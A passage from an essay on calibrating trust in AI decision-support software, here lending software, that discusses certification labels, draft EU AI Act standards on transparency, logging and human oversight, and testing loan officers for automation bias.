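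The table is more convincing as a reason to give different people different information. Patients can't easily judge a diagnosis, but they can use their doctors' opinions of the app. This fits Ferrario and Loi's view that patients' trust should depend on the doctor and the tool together.

Liao and Sundar suggest that openness may also make people think well of a developer's intentions without changing their view of the system's ability. This might be why people who read about the skin-lesion AI's limitations trusted it more. A developer who admits to weaknesses seems honest, though even an honest developer can make a bad product.

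### What a label can certify

With a label, the loan officer would not have to read test reports or explanations, because experts would already have checked the software. Her trust would also be better founded in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, but only if the software lost its label when it got worse. If auditors visit once a year and the provider updates the software every month, the software could keep its label for most of a year after a harmful update.

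What the auditors checked also matters. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a standard for quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. A company that meets it should have sound procedures for building and maintaining its products, but a user still wouldn't know how often any one product is right. The newsletter also mentions a proposed ISO/IEC standard for assessing whether AI systems work correctly, which had only reached a vote on whether to start the project. An officer who sees a "certified AI" label could easily think the system had been assessed for correctness when auditors had only checked the company's procedures.

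People tend to defer to authorities, which makes this mistake more likely. If a label from a lax auditor raises trust as much as one from a strict auditor, labels will have the same problem as explanations that persuade people whatever their content. Liao and Sundar recommend testing cues on systems of different quality. To test a label, researchers could give participants both good and bad systems. The label would match the system's quality for half the participants and appear at random for the rest, and researchers would see whether people learn when to ignore it. Finding only that people trust labelled systems more would not show that labels work.

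Like an overall accuracy figure, a label is the same for every recommendation, right or wrong. It can help a bank decide whether to buy the software, but it doesn't show the bank's officers which recommendations to overrule.

### Who the draft European standards would inform

In the EU, companies will be able to use certain technical standards to show that they comply with the AI Act. Two draft European standards, prEN 18229-2 on transparency and prEN 18229-3 on human oversight, concern what people learn about a system. A third draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, the automatic recording of events while a system runs.

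In February 2026, ETUC described a single draft covering all three subjects. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed them as three separate parts, all still under development. According to a notice from the German standards body DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft on human oversight came out in Germany on 7 August and was open for public comment until 7 October.

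Outsiders have had trouble following the development of EU standards for AI because ongoing projects are confidential. In late November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the transparency draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the audience for the human oversight draft in the same words. For lending software, that usually means the provider, whose information would go first to the deployer. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines the deployer as the person or body "using an AI system under its authority", which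 here is the bank, not the loan officer. A provider could therefore give the bank a thorough account of the software's weaknesses that never reaches the loan officer.

The human oversight draft goes further, with headings in DIN's table of contents on helping "designated persons" interpret outputs, training material for them, and functions that let them disregard, override or reverse an output. These seem to be the people assigned to oversee the system. The officer would benefit if the bank gave her that role, but perhaps not if it gave the role to a supervisor instead. None of the headings mentions applicants or other affected people.

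The draft also has clauses on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI outputs. According to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the Act requires providers to enable people to be aware of this tendency. The paper examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for it between providers and deployers. The division matters because the provider can write a warning about over-reliance, but the bank, as deployer, decides how many applications the officer has to process in an hour.

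A warning about automation bias may do little by itself, because the introductions in the skin-lesion experiment achieved little. The draft's clause on testing for the bias seems more promising. The bank could give officers old applications for loans that have since been repaid or defaulted on, include some that the software got wrong, and count how often officers follow the wrong advice. It could then show each officer which mistakes she missed, so that she doesn't have to wait years to find out.
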